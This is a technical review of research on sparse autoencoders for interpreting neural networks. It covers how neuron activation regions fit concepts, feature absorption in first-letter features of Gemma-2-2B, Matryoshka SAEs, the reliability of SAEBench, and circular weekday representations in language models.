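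Extra boundaries help only if they remove the right inputs. Competition raises a neuron's F1 for tench if it removes many photographs of other classes and few of tench, just as adding a well-chosen second neuron would. If it removes mostly tench photographs, F1 falls.

Zhang and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with this explanation. Training also gives a Top-K SAE different weights from a ReLU SAE, so its neurons may have better half-spaces even without the competition. To test this, one could switch off the competition in a trained Top-K SAE, leaving only the ReLU, and measure how much each neuron's F1 changes.

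Whether such a neuron still counts as single depends on the purpose. For detection it is one neuron, because a person who wants to know if a photograph shows a tench has to look at only one number. Explaining that number also requires the scores of the other neurons. If someone deleted neuron 3 in the example above, neuron 1 would become active at 0, although its own weights had not changed. The coati detector in the previous section needed 999 neurons, each comparing the coati prototype with one other. In a Top-K SAE with k = 1, the activation rule makes the same kind of comparison between each neuron and all the rest, but the result appears as the activation of one neuron.

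### The arrangements that suit each type of SAE

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Projecting Assumptions* that the choice of SAE limits which concepts a researcher can find. For a neuron to be active on just one concept, its activation region must match how that concept's examples are laid out, and the activation rule limits the possible regions. Each type of SAE therefore comes with an implicit assumption about how concepts are arranged. The table includes SpaDE, an SAE the same researchers designed for a wider range of arrangements.

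| Type of SAE | Activation region of one neuron | Concepts that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | A half-space | Concepts that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
| Top-K | One or more pyramids that widen without limit from a common point | Concepts in different directions from that point, with similar numbers of dimensions |
| SpaDE | An area near the neuron's own point | Concepts that are far enough apart |

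Each SpaDE neuron has a point in the space of activations, and its score increases as inputs get closer to that point. The activation rule, called sparsemax, adds the same amount to every score so that the positive results sum to 1, and sets the rest to zero. For example, scores of −0.1, −0.5 and −2 become 0.7, 0.3 and 0. As in a Top-K SAE, whether a neuron is active depends on the other neurons' scores.

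The pyramids describe Top-K neurons without an encoder bias. Without a bias, doubling an input's distance from the common point doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so each neuron's region depends only on direction. The Top-K neurons of Zhang and colleagues have biases, as in the example with a constant score of 1, so their regions can also depend on distance.

To test the idea, Hindupur and colleagues arranged six clusters around a centre at 60-degree intervals, alternately at distances of 1 and 3. The three inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer three, so a straight line can separate any outer cluster from the other five, but not an inner one. The best ReLU neurons had an F1 of 1 for an outer cluster and at most 0.5 for an inner one. The best SpaDE neurons reached 1 for both, and Top-K neurons had middling scores for both.

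A neuron scores an F1 of 0.5 if it is active on the inner cluster and two others of the same size. A better-placed line could include the inner cluster and only one outer neighbour, for an F1 of 0.67, so the trained ReLU neurons did worse than the geometry required. A second neuron, with its line tilted the other way, could exclude that neighbour, and the two neurons together would separate the inner cluster almost perfectly. Hindupur and colleagues scored neurons only one at a time, so their low ReLU scores show that no single neuron fitted the inner cluster, but not whether a group did.

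Another of their experiments used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. Top-K SAEs explained more than 80% of a cluster's variation only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so a value of k that suits a simple concept can be too small for a complicated one. Zhang and colleagues' comparison doesn't show this limitation because they chose the best SAE separately for each concept, from a wide range of values of k. The 12 concepts that did best with one Top-K neuron may therefore have done so in different SAEs.

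Hindupur and colleagues also used Imagenette, but trained SAEs of only 200 neurons on activations from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. The best SpaDE neurons had a perfect F1 for tench, English springers, French horns and gas pumps, and SpaDE had the most selective neurons for every class. The scores are not directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, who used a different image model and different training, but in both studies a single neuron did well once its activation region was no longer a half-space. Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that SpaDE is the best choice in general. Its neurons can become so specialised that each fits only a special case, and all the concepts in the study were mutually exclusive.

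*Projecting Assumptions* focuses on the encoder, but the decoder involves a similar choice. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares what the decoder can reconstruct under each option. If each neuron stands for a direction, the decoder can scale that direction by any positive amount, so the possible reconstructions form an unbounded cone. If each neuron stands for a point, the reconstruction lies within the convex hull of a few of those points.

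### A class left out of training

Zhang and colleagues also trained SAEs on only nine of the Imagenette classes, leaving out tench, and then searched the finished SAEs for neurons that detected it. With tench in the training data, a single Top-K neuron had scored 0.98. Without it, the best combination of Top-K neurons scored 0.80. For ReLU SAEs the best score fell from 0.87 to 0.74. (The 0.768 above came from one particular SAE, while these are the best scores across many.)

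The ReLU group had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61. It would be active on 61 out of 100 tench photographs and on about four photographs of other things. Neurons that had developed for other classes could thus pick out a majority of the tench with few false alarms. Leaving out tench did little harm to the nine remaining classes, for which the error changed by at most 0.012.

Several things made the test easier. Tench is the most separable of ten easy classes. The SAEs were trained without tench, but the researchers used labelled photographs of tench to choose the neurons. They also kept the same image model, whose activations already separated tench from the other classes. The result shows that an SAE can have neurons that jointly detect a class absent from its training, but not that anyone would have noticed the class without knowing what to look for. Zhang and colleagues suggest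 that an unusually low score for one class, while the other scores stay the same, might indicate that the class is new.

### Inputs unlike any photograph

A group can separate a class from the other nine and still be active in the empty space around the photographs. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues made artificial points with realistic lengths but random directions, and kept those outside the convex hull of the real data. When these points made up 20% of the test, only 2.2% of them fell inside the selected activation regions for the photographs, and 0.6% fell inside those for the sentences.

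Random points are probably easy to exclude, because in hundreds of dimensions most of them lie far from any class. Photographs of carp would be a harder test for a tench detector. As Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to excluding even the random points when choosing neurons, the share of real photographs on the wrong side rose from 4.1% to 6.6% for ReLU SAEs and from 1.9% to 4.9% for Top-K SAEs.

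For the sentences, the same error rose only from 17.0% to 17.8%, but it was already high. If these figures are averages over the five ratings, the selected neurons did only slightly better than a group that was never active. Such a group would miss every sentence with a given rating, and because the five ratings' shares of the sentences add up to 100%, its average error would be 20%.

### What a linear classifier finds and the SAE does not

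On Imagenette, the linear SVM reached an F1 of about 0.998. The best Top-K combinations reached 0.897 and the best ReLU combinations 0.752. The tench class scored higher than the corresponding figure for each type of SAE, so the SAE figures are presumably averages over the classes.

The comparison favours the SVM, which used labels to set all 768 of its weights. The SAEs trained without labels, and the researchers used labels only to select neurons afterwards. The SVM also scored its 0.998 on its own training photographs, but memorisation is unlikely to account for much of that score. A linear classifier with 768 inputs can fit random half-and-half labels for only about 1,500 points, and Imagenette has several times as many photographs.

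The activations therefore contain nearly all the information needed to tell the ten classes apart with one flat boundary per class. SAE training rewards good reconstruction from few active neurons, so it favours a boundary around chain saws only if that boundary makes reconstruction easier. A researcher who has labelled examples of a class will usually get a better detector by training a linear probe than by searching an SAE for neurons. An SAE is more useful when nobody has labels, but then nobody can calculate F1, and a neuron that seems to represent tench may miss a third of the tench photos without anyone noticing.

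## First letters and prefixes: concepts inside concepts

The ten photo classes in Imagenette don't overlap, but many concepts lie inside broader ones. Every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s", so "starts with st" is nested in "starts with s". A neuron for "starts with st" has to exclude all other "s" words, while a neuron for "starts with s" has to include every "st" word. Geometry can make the narrower concept hard to represent. Training causes a separate problem for the broader concept, whose neuron tends to be inactive on particular words that start with "s".

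### A disc inside a disc

A large disc with a radius of 2 can stand for a broad concept, and a small disc with a radius of 1 at its centre can stand for a narrower concept inside it. If all other data lie to the left of the large disc, a vertical line can separate the disc from them, so one neuron is enough to represent the broad concept.

No single neuron can separate the small disc from the ring around it, because any line with the whole small disc on one side also has part of the ring on that side. If the points fill the large disc evenly, the best single neuron for the small disc has an F1 of about 0.48. Four neurons whose boundaries form a square around the small disc reach 0.88, because the only ring points that activate all four are in the corners of the square. Eight neurons whose boundaries form an octagon reach 0.97.

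The small disc has an area of π, and a regular polygon with m sides that just encloses it has an area of m × tan(π/m). The polygon's extra area is 0.86 with four sides, 0.17 with eight and 0.04 with sixteen. For smooth, rounded concepts in r dimensions, Zhang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at least as fast as m^(−2/(r−1)). In the plane, doubling the number of neurons cuts the error to about a quarter. In 11 dimensions, halving the error can take 32 times as many neurons. The error never reaches zero if the ring touches the disc, but words are separate points, so a boundary can pass through the gaps between them.

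A nested concept can lie at the edge of the broader one. If the broader concept were a triangle and the narrower one its tip, a single line would separate the tip from the rest. Language models have so many dimensions that the words starting with "st" might well form such a tip, and one neuron could then represent them. Whether an SAE contains that neuron depends on its training.

### The neuron that missed "short"

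Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used spelling to test whether SAE neurons do what they appear to do. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model that reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each prompt gave a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then an unfinished line about another word, such as "dog". The researchers recorded the activations at that last word and trained linear probes to read its first letter, using 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing. For each letter, they then searched SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for this model and picked the neuron whose weights were closest in direction to the probe's.

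No SAE did as well as the probes. The letter neurons had high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active neurons, and low precision and high recall in denser SAEs. Neuron 6510, a neuron for s in an SAE with an L0 of 59, had an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most words that start with s but not on "short". Neuron 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", was active on that word instead.

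To find where the information about the first letter had gone, the researchers set neurons to zero and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. For "short", neuron 1085 had by far the largest effect. Its decoder direction was only slightly similar to the probe's, with a cosine similarity of 0.12 (1 means the same direction), about a fifth of that of neuron 6510. But neuron 1085 was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the s direction. When the researchers removed that direction from neuron 1085, setting the neuron to zero no longer had a significant effect.

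Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It differs from feature splitting, in which several neurons divide a concept between them. For example, another SAE had one neuron for words that start with a lowercase l and another for words that start with a capital L. A person who finds both neurons can still recognise words that start with either form of the letter. With absorption, the neuron looks like a detector for the whole letter, and a person can't tell from its strongest examples which words it misses.

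### Why training rewards absorption

Suppose the model represents "starts with s" by a direction f₁ and the word "short" by a direction f₂. The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. An ordinary s word has the activations f₁, and "short" has f₁ + f₂. An SAE with one neuron for each direction can reconstruct both sets of activations exactly. On "short", each neuron has an activation of 1, so the sparsity penalty applies to a total activation of 2.

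Now suppose the "short" neuron has the decoder direction f₁ + f₂ and the s neuron has the weights f₁ − f₂. On "short", the s neuron scores 1 − 1 = 0 and is inactive, and the "short" neuron alone reconstructs f₁ + f₂. The reconstruction is still exact, but the total activation is now 1. Nothing changes for ordinary s words.

The general proof moves any share δ of the s direction, from 0 to 1, into the "short" neuron. If p is the share of inputs that are "short" and q the share that are other s words, the average total activation is

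p(2 − δ) + q.

This falls as δ rises, while the reconstruction error stays at zero, so training favours full absorption. The proof allows decoder directions of any length. If they all had length 1, the "short" neuron would need an activation of 1.41, which is still less than 2.

With the weights f₁, the s neuron would be active on every s word, including "short", so its gap is not due to a limit of half-spaces. A neuron group cannot close the gap, because adding neurons to a group never raises recall.

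Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in small SAEs trained on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, each got its own accurate neuron. When one feature could occur only with another, the neuron for the broader feature was inactive whenever the narrower one was present. Even when the nesting was imperfect, with the narrower feature occurring without the broader one 5% of the time, the narrower feature's presence lowered the broader neuron's activation from 1.00 to 0.67.

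In language models, the researchers looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main neurons. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other neuron had a clearly larger effect on the spelling than the rest and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma-2-2B and some for two other models, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low because it leaves out words that several neurons absorb together and words on which the letter neuron is only weakly active.

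### The letters in 36 SAEs

Zhang and colleagues repeated the task with all 168,964 tokens in Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space. They used 36 SAEs, half ReLU and half Top-K, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 neurons each. A linear probe identified the first letter with an accuracy of 0.958. The prompts again included spelling examples, which may make first letters easier to identify than in ordinary text.

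The researchers defined a letter's node as the neuron active on the fewest tokens overall, among neurons active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. A node matches its letter if at least 70% of the tokens that activate it start with that letter. Only 5% of the 936 combinations of SAE and letter passed this test. Choosing the neuron with the highest F1 instead also gave 5%, so the strict definition of a node does not explain the low rate.

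In 55% of the combinations, the node covered its letter and no other letter but was too broad. These nodes were typically active on 97% of their letter's tokens, and on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter contains. Many of the extra tokens had the letter in second place. Nodes were active on 25–90% of such tokens, but on only 3–27% of tokens with the letter in neither of the first two places. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the SAEs represent roughly "the letter near the start". Their own examples fit this description loosely, since the node for b is also active on "getBean" and "listBox", where b is the fourth and the fifth letter but begins a second word.

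They also tried to describe the nodes in words. They gave a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, 30 tokens that activated a node and 30 that did not, and it wrote a rule of at most 20 words. It then used the rule to pick out new tokens. The rule for b scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

The difference arises because the samples contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group, while most of the vocabulary does not activate the node. Suppose a rule accepts 92% of the tokens that activate a node and 6% of those that do not. In a sample with 100 of each, it accepts 92 correct tokens and 6 wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.93. In a vocabulary with 7,000 tokens that activate the node and 162,000 that do not, the same rule accepts 6,440 correct tokens and 9,720 wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.56. So a description of a neuron can pass a balanced test even if most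 of the tokens that fit it do not activate the neuron.

### Missing words or mixing letters

How well an SAE represents a letter depends heavily on L0. The table shows averages for three Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 neurons each. The letter neuron is the one whose weights best match the letter's probe. A narrower neuron is any other neuron that has at least half of its activations on tokens starting with that letter.

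| L0 | Chance that the letter neuron is active when a narrower one is | Precision of the letter neuron | F1 of the letter neuron | F1 with up to four more neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 160 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 640 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

At an L0 of 40, a narrower neuron is active without the letter neuron on 35% of a letter's tokens. At an L0 of 640 this hardly ever happens, but the letter neuron is active on at least half the tokens of about nine different letters. The intermediate SAE has the highest F1 of the three, but its precision is still below one half. Neuron groups help most in the densest SAE, where there are many wrong tokens to exclude, but that SAE's F1 remains low.

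An SAE can have a low absorption rate and still have poor letter neurons. The ReLU SAEs had rates of at most 7.8%. But in those with an L0 below about 50, the main neurons for a letter were active on only 9–70% of its tokens, and no other neuron represented the letter on the rest.

### Prefixes without neurons of their own

To test whether the SAEs preserve nesting, Zhang and colleagues compared the nodes of 1,614 pairs of nested concepts in each SAE, making 58,104 comparisons in all. Besides prefixes, the pairs included word lists inside broader groups, such as weekdays inside words about time. A pair stays nested if the narrower concept's node lies inside the broader concept's node, again with a threshold of 70%. As a control, they replaced some of the narrower concepts with random subsets of the same size.

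| Pair | Stays nested | Both have the same node | Neither node inside the other | Broader concept has no usable node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-letter prefix in its letter | 0.3% | 38.2% | 26.8% | 34.3% |
| Random subset of the letter | 0.1% | 64.1% | 1.4% | 34.3% |
| Word list in its group | 12.4% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 6.6% |
| Random subset of the group | 0.8% | 79.0% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| All pairs, without controls | 0.8% | 39.4% | 29.3% | 30.1% |

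In the small remainder, the order of the nodes is reversed.

Where a letter has a node, that node covers 96% of its prefixes, so the figure of 0.8% doesn't mean that the SAEs scattered the narrower concepts at random. Usually the prefix just has no separate neuron. In one SAE, "wa" has the same node as w. The prefix "tw" also has the node of w, which is smaller than the node of t and barely overlaps with it. Since a letter's node means something like "the letter near the start", a prefix often activates the nodes of both its letters, and by definition the smaller one counts as the prefix's node. Sometimes a prefix does have its own neuron. One of the wider SAEs has a neuron for "sw" that is active on 331 training tokens, 72% of which also activate the node of s.

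Several neurons together could approximate the small disc, but these SAEs rarely contain the right ones for a prefix. The best single neuron had an F1 above 0.7 in 0.3% of cases, and the best group the researchers built had one in 1.3%. Groups were more useful for tokens with both a leading space and a capital first letter. No single neuron in any SAE reached an F1 of 0.7 for that combination, but the space neuron and the capital neuron together reached it in 36% of the SAEs.

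Sensible hierarchies are easier to find by starting from the neurons. For each neuron, Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest other neuron that covered at least 70% of its tokens. When this broader neuron was active on less than 1% of all tokens, 70% of the pairs they tested had the right relation in meaning. The neurons for Reuters and CNN, for example, lay inside one for news media. However, for 87% of the neurons that lay inside another, the broader neuron was active on more than 10% of all tokens, and only 3% of those pairs had the right relation.

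### Takeover or overlap

According to Chanin and colleagues, absorption happens when the neuron for a narrower concept, such as "short", takes over part of the broader concept that contains it. Their proof shows why training would favour this, and the experiments on neuron 1085 show it happening for one word.

Zhang and colleagues see absorption as an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. In one SAE, the s neuron missed 682 test tokens that start with s, and neuron 2108 alone absorbed 306 of them. That neuron responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, as in "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens that activate it start with s. Across 31 SAEs, they found 7,067 absorbing neurons, and about half of the tokens that activated these neurons did not start with the relevant letter. Many of these neurons represent a word together with its translations.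 One responds to "love", "Liebe", "aime" and "amor", which do not all start with the same letter.

They also report that none of the 7,067 neurons lies inside the main neuron for its letter. This is weaker evidence against takeover as a general account than the tokens outside the letter, because an absorbing neuron is by definition active on tokens that leave the main neuron inactive. In the example with f₁ and f₂, the "short" neuron would not lie inside the s neuron either, even though "short" is wholly inside the concept.

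Each account may fit different neurons. Neuron 1085 responds to variants of a single s word, while neuron 2108 responds to a letter sequence that can occur anywhere. In both accounts, training similarly favors one active neuron over two on the tokens that both concepts share. But the mechanism can differ. In the worked example, the s neuron's score falls to zero. In the sparsest Top-K SAEs, the letter neuron's score was still positive on 85–96% of the tokens where only a narrower neuron was active, but other neurons had higher scores.

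If the absorbing neuron responds only to s words, a researcher can repair the letter neuron by counting any token that activates either neuron as an s word. Doing the same with neuron 2108 would recover 306 tokens but would also wrongly include "estanding", which doesn't start with s.

Absorption accounts for only 19% of the tokens that a letter's node misses. Among the rest are Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber", which nodes often miss. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the language model, which represents the first letter of these words only weakly. A better SAE would not restore information that is weak in its input.

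### SAEs with hierarchy built in

If the training objective causes absorption, changing the objective might prevent it. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct the activations several times, first with a small set of neurons and then with larger sets that include the earlier ones. The training loss is the sum of the errors and sparsity penalties from all these reconstructions.

In the example with f₁ and f₂, suppose the first set contains the s neuron but not the "short" neuron. On "short", the first reconstruction has a squared error of 1 if the s neuron is active, because only f₂ is missing, and 2 if it is inactive, because both directions are missing. Full absorption still lowers the penalty, but the added error now outweighs that reduction unless λ is above 0.5. This protection depends on the two neurons being in different sets. If both are in the first set, absorption lowers the total loss as before.

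*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests the idea on artificial data in which narrower features always occur with their broader feature. The ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE avoided it. According to the summary in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than other designs on Gemma-2-2B, but they take more compute to train and do not reliably produce the same useful neurons from one training run to the next.

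In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) compared several SAE designs on a larger artificial dataset whose true features are known. It has 16,384 features, of which 10,880 form 128 trees. In each tree, a narrower feature can occur only if the broader one above it does, and features directly below the same broader one never occur together. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 and the decoder directions closest to the true features, even though their reconstructions were poor. No design was perfect, although the data fit the assumptions behind SAEs exactly.

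Real concepts may not form trees. Zhang and colleagues point out that "tw" lies inside the nodes of both t and w, so it has two broader concepts. They suggest SAEs whose structure allows a concept to have more than one parent. None of their 36 SAEs was a Matryoshka SAE, so we don't know whether more letters and prefixes would have matching neurons in one.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

Much of the evidence that one SAE is better than another comes from SAEBench, a standard set of tests that also supplied the 36 SAEs above. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of SAEBench's measures. He helped create SAEBench and led the work on absorption, so he was partly checking his own tools.

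Two measures of SAE quality, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased probe, for example one trained on data in which all doctors are male. It then switches off the SAE neurons most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears. On artificial data, a perfect SAE scored lower on this measure than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the neurons for one class and checks whether probes for other classes keep working. At its standard setting, its scores barely correlated with how closely the SAEs matched the true features. When the tests switched off 500 neurons, both measures' scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

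The scores also vary randomly. When Chanin repeated the perturbation test on the same SAE with 50 neurons switched off, the average score was 0.094, but two individual scores had to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. The most reliable measure trains probes on a few SAE neurons at a time, across 113 datasets. With five neurons, differences as small as 0.008 were reliable.

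The audit also compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained three times. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, which is a poor guide to whether neurons represent the right concepts. The measures agreed more when the SAEs had very different designs. Researchers can therefore use SAEBench to broadly compare Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary ones, but they cannot use most of its scores to determine which Matryoshka variant is best.

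Chanin left out the absorption measure because it is meant to diagnose one specific failure. The result that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption in Gemma-2-2B thus depends on a measure that the audit did not test. Zhang and colleagues provide some independent support for that measure. They also counted absorption as the share of a letter's tokens on which only a narrower neuron was active, without using the probe to judge each token. Across their Top-K SAEs, this count had a correlation of 0.975 with the version that used the probe throughout.

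## Days of the week: concepts arranged in a circle

Each day of the week has two neighbours, with Sunday next to Monday, and no day is nested inside another the way a prefix is nested inside its letter. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models represent the seven days as points around a circle, in this order. A single neuron can pick out any one day on such a circle but only some combinations of days, and it cannot track the position in the week.

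### Finding the circle

Engels and colleagues searched SAEs trained on two language models, GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B. An SAE could reconstruct a circle from two neurons, but both would have to be active at almost every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The researchers therefore expected many neurons spread around the circle, each with a decoder direction close to those of its neighbours. They grouped neurons with similar decoder directions, reconstructed the activations using one group at a time, and plotted the results along the directions in which they varied most.

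In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the right order. In Mistral, the days and the months did too. The researchers recognised these circles by eye, but an automatic score for features that do not split into simpler parts also ranked the days 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th among GPT-2's 1,000 groups.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions. Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what guessing would produce, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

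For the intervention, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activations at the day's name to a point on a circle, with day number k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

They then replaced Monday's point on the circle with Friday's and set the rest of the activations at that word to their average over all prompts. If the model uses the circle to identify the day, its answer to "Two days from Monday is" should change from Wednesday to Sunday. In early layers, this shifted the model's output towards the new answer almost as much as copying in all the activations from a real Friday prompt.

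The model therefore reads the starting day from the circle but need not move around it to count forward. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activations into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually answered 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. The model uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for ordinary and calendar sums. Switching them off cut its accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. A circle for the answer appears only several layers later. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions that count forward, so other models may work differently.

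### Which days one neuron can isolate

Suppose the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, about 51.4 degrees apart. A neuron whose weights point towards Tuesday has a weighted sum of 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday (the cosine of 51.4 degrees), and less for the other days. With any threshold between 0.62 and 1, the neuron is active only for Tuesday.

To isolate the weekend, the weights should point halfway between Saturday and Sunday. Both days then have a weighted sum of 0.90, while Friday and Monday have 0.22. The same method works for any run of consecutive days.

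| Length of the run | Thresholds that isolate it |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.62 to 1 |
| 2 days | 0.22 to 0.90 |
| 3 days | −0.22 to 0.62 |
| 4 days | −0.62 to 0.22 |
| 5 days | −0.90 to −0.22 |
| 6 days | −1 to −0.62 |

A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so a neuron can isolate only runs of consecutive days. There are 42 runs of one to six days. Adding the empty set and the whole week gives 44 of the 128 possible sets. Cover's formula gives the same count for seven points and two inputs.

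A single neuron cannot represent the set of Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because these days are not consecutive. The neuron would have to be active on Monday and Wednesday but inactive on Tuesday and Thursday. This is impossible because the line from Monday to Wednesday crosses the line from Tuesday to Thursday, like the diagonals of a square.

Three neurons can isolate Monday, Wednesday and Friday if one excludes Tuesday, another excludes Thursday and the third excludes the weekend. Two neurons are not enough, because each can exclude only one run of consecutive days. By the same reasoning, 70 of the possible sets of days need two neurons, 14 need three, and none needs more.

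Zhang and colleagues prove that a neuron group can separate a concept if no other example lies inside the concept's convex hull. Groups can therefore isolate every set of days, because no day lies inside the convex hull of the others. The concept "any weekday name" fails this condition if other words, such as "table", are at the centre of the circle. Any neuron that is active on all seven days is then also active on "table", so adding more neurons cannot separate the days from it.

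With an extra dimension, a single neuron can separate the weekday names from other words. For example, if the names were one unit above the circle's plane and the other words stayed in it, the neuron could measure height. Engels and colleagues found a suitable dimension, which they call intensity, and the weekday group varies most along it. The circle widens as intensity increases, so the shape is more like a cone. If other words are near the tip, one flat cut separates them from the days.

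The extra dimension also helps with single days. A faint Tuesday with a radius of 0.5 would fall below a fixed threshold of 0.8. But if height equals radius, a neuron can subtract 0.8 times the height instead of a fixed 0.8. The faint Tuesday then scores 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, while Monday and Wednesday score below zero at any radius.

Activations from real text are more scattered. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, took web excerpts that end in the name of a day and measured where Llama 3.1 8B places them in the plane of the circle. Activations for the same day were typically 0.65 radii from their average, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. A threshold halfway between 0.62 and 1 leaves a margin of 0.19 on each side. If the scatter were normally distributed and equal in all directions, a neuron limited to this plane would miss about a third of the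 Tuesdays.

Most of the scatter comes from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii. With that much scatter, the neuron would miss about one Tuesday in eight. A real neuron has thousands of inputs outside the plane, which might let it correct for some of the shift.

### Sets and quantities

F1 can measure how well a neuron fits a set such as "Tuesday", which a word either belongs to or does not. It cannot measure how well a neuron tracks position in the week, because position is a quantity that has a value for every day. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between presence-coding features, which let a linear classifier detect whether something applies, and value-coding features, which let a linear formula recover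 a number.

Position on a circle needs at least two coordinates. A single number that changes smoothly around the circle must return to its starting value, so it takes the same value in at least two places. For example, if Monday is at angle zero, the cosine is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, but the sine is 0.78 for Tuesday and −0.78 for Sunday.

One number could give each day of the week a different value, but it would not preserve the days' order around the circle. For example, numbering the days from Monday as 1 to Sunday as 7 puts Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, even though they are consecutive days. This limit comes from the circular arrangement, so choosing different neurons would not remove it.

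Researchers disagree about whether models treat the week as a continuous quantity. Engels and colleagues found that the phrase "very early on Monday" moves Mistral's activations towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moves them towards Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) offers further evidence for continuity. Its experiments moved activations along curves fitted through known examples, and distances along the curves matched the changes in the models' output probabilities.

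Gupta and colleagues argue that the model has seven separate states, not a continuous ring. They reproduced the shift for times of day, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size in a direction outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

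As prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" became more evenly balanced, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle rather than around it from one day to the other, so uncertainty about the day does not fill the gaps between days either.

Gupta and colleagues also found that the output changes smoothly only when they intervene in a late layer. When they intervene in an early layer, the output barely changes near each day and changes quickly between days. They acknowledge that part of this pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, and that a concept with seven values is especially likely to look discrete. Their evidence supports treating the weekdays as seven sets that happen to lie on a circle, but it does not show whether quantities such as temperature should also be treated as sets.

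Separate words can form a circle because of how people use them. In text, January occurs near February and December more often than near August. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that word-embedding models arrange the months in a circle when how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. The circle can persist even when no sentence in the text mentions two months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends this to other symmetries, including one among musical chords that produces the circle of fifths.

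### Covering a curve with neurons

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* describes two ways an SAE can represent a curved shape. In the first, called capture, the same small group of neurons is active on every input from the shape, and the strengths of their activations give the input's position along it. Two neurons could capture a circle with activations of 2 + cos θ and 2 + sin θ, where θ is the angle, if a constant in the decoder cancelled the 2s. Neither neuron would represent a single day such as Tuesday, because both would be active for every day.

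In the second, called tiling, each neuron covers only part of the shape. The tiling is shattered if the neurons cover nearly separate parts, and diluted if many overlapping neurons are active at each point and no small group accounts for the whole shape. A shattered circle can have one neuron for each day, which is ideal for detecting a particular day, such as Tuesday. But a person has to read all seven neurons to recover the position in the week. Counting the seven as a neuron group would not help, because neurons for different days are rarely active together.

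The researchers first trained Top-K SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four neurons were active at once. The shapes shattered when fewer neurons were active and became diluted when more were.

None of the five SAE designs tested on Llama 3.1 8B captured shapes compactly. Reconstructions kept improving as the number of neurons grew well past the number of dimensions each shape occupied. Among the neurons for calendar years, some were active on years ending in a particular digit, while others covered a decade. For days of the week, different neurons responded most strongly around different days. Top-K SAEs divided the space by angle and ReLU SAEs by straight boundaries, as their activation rules would suggest.

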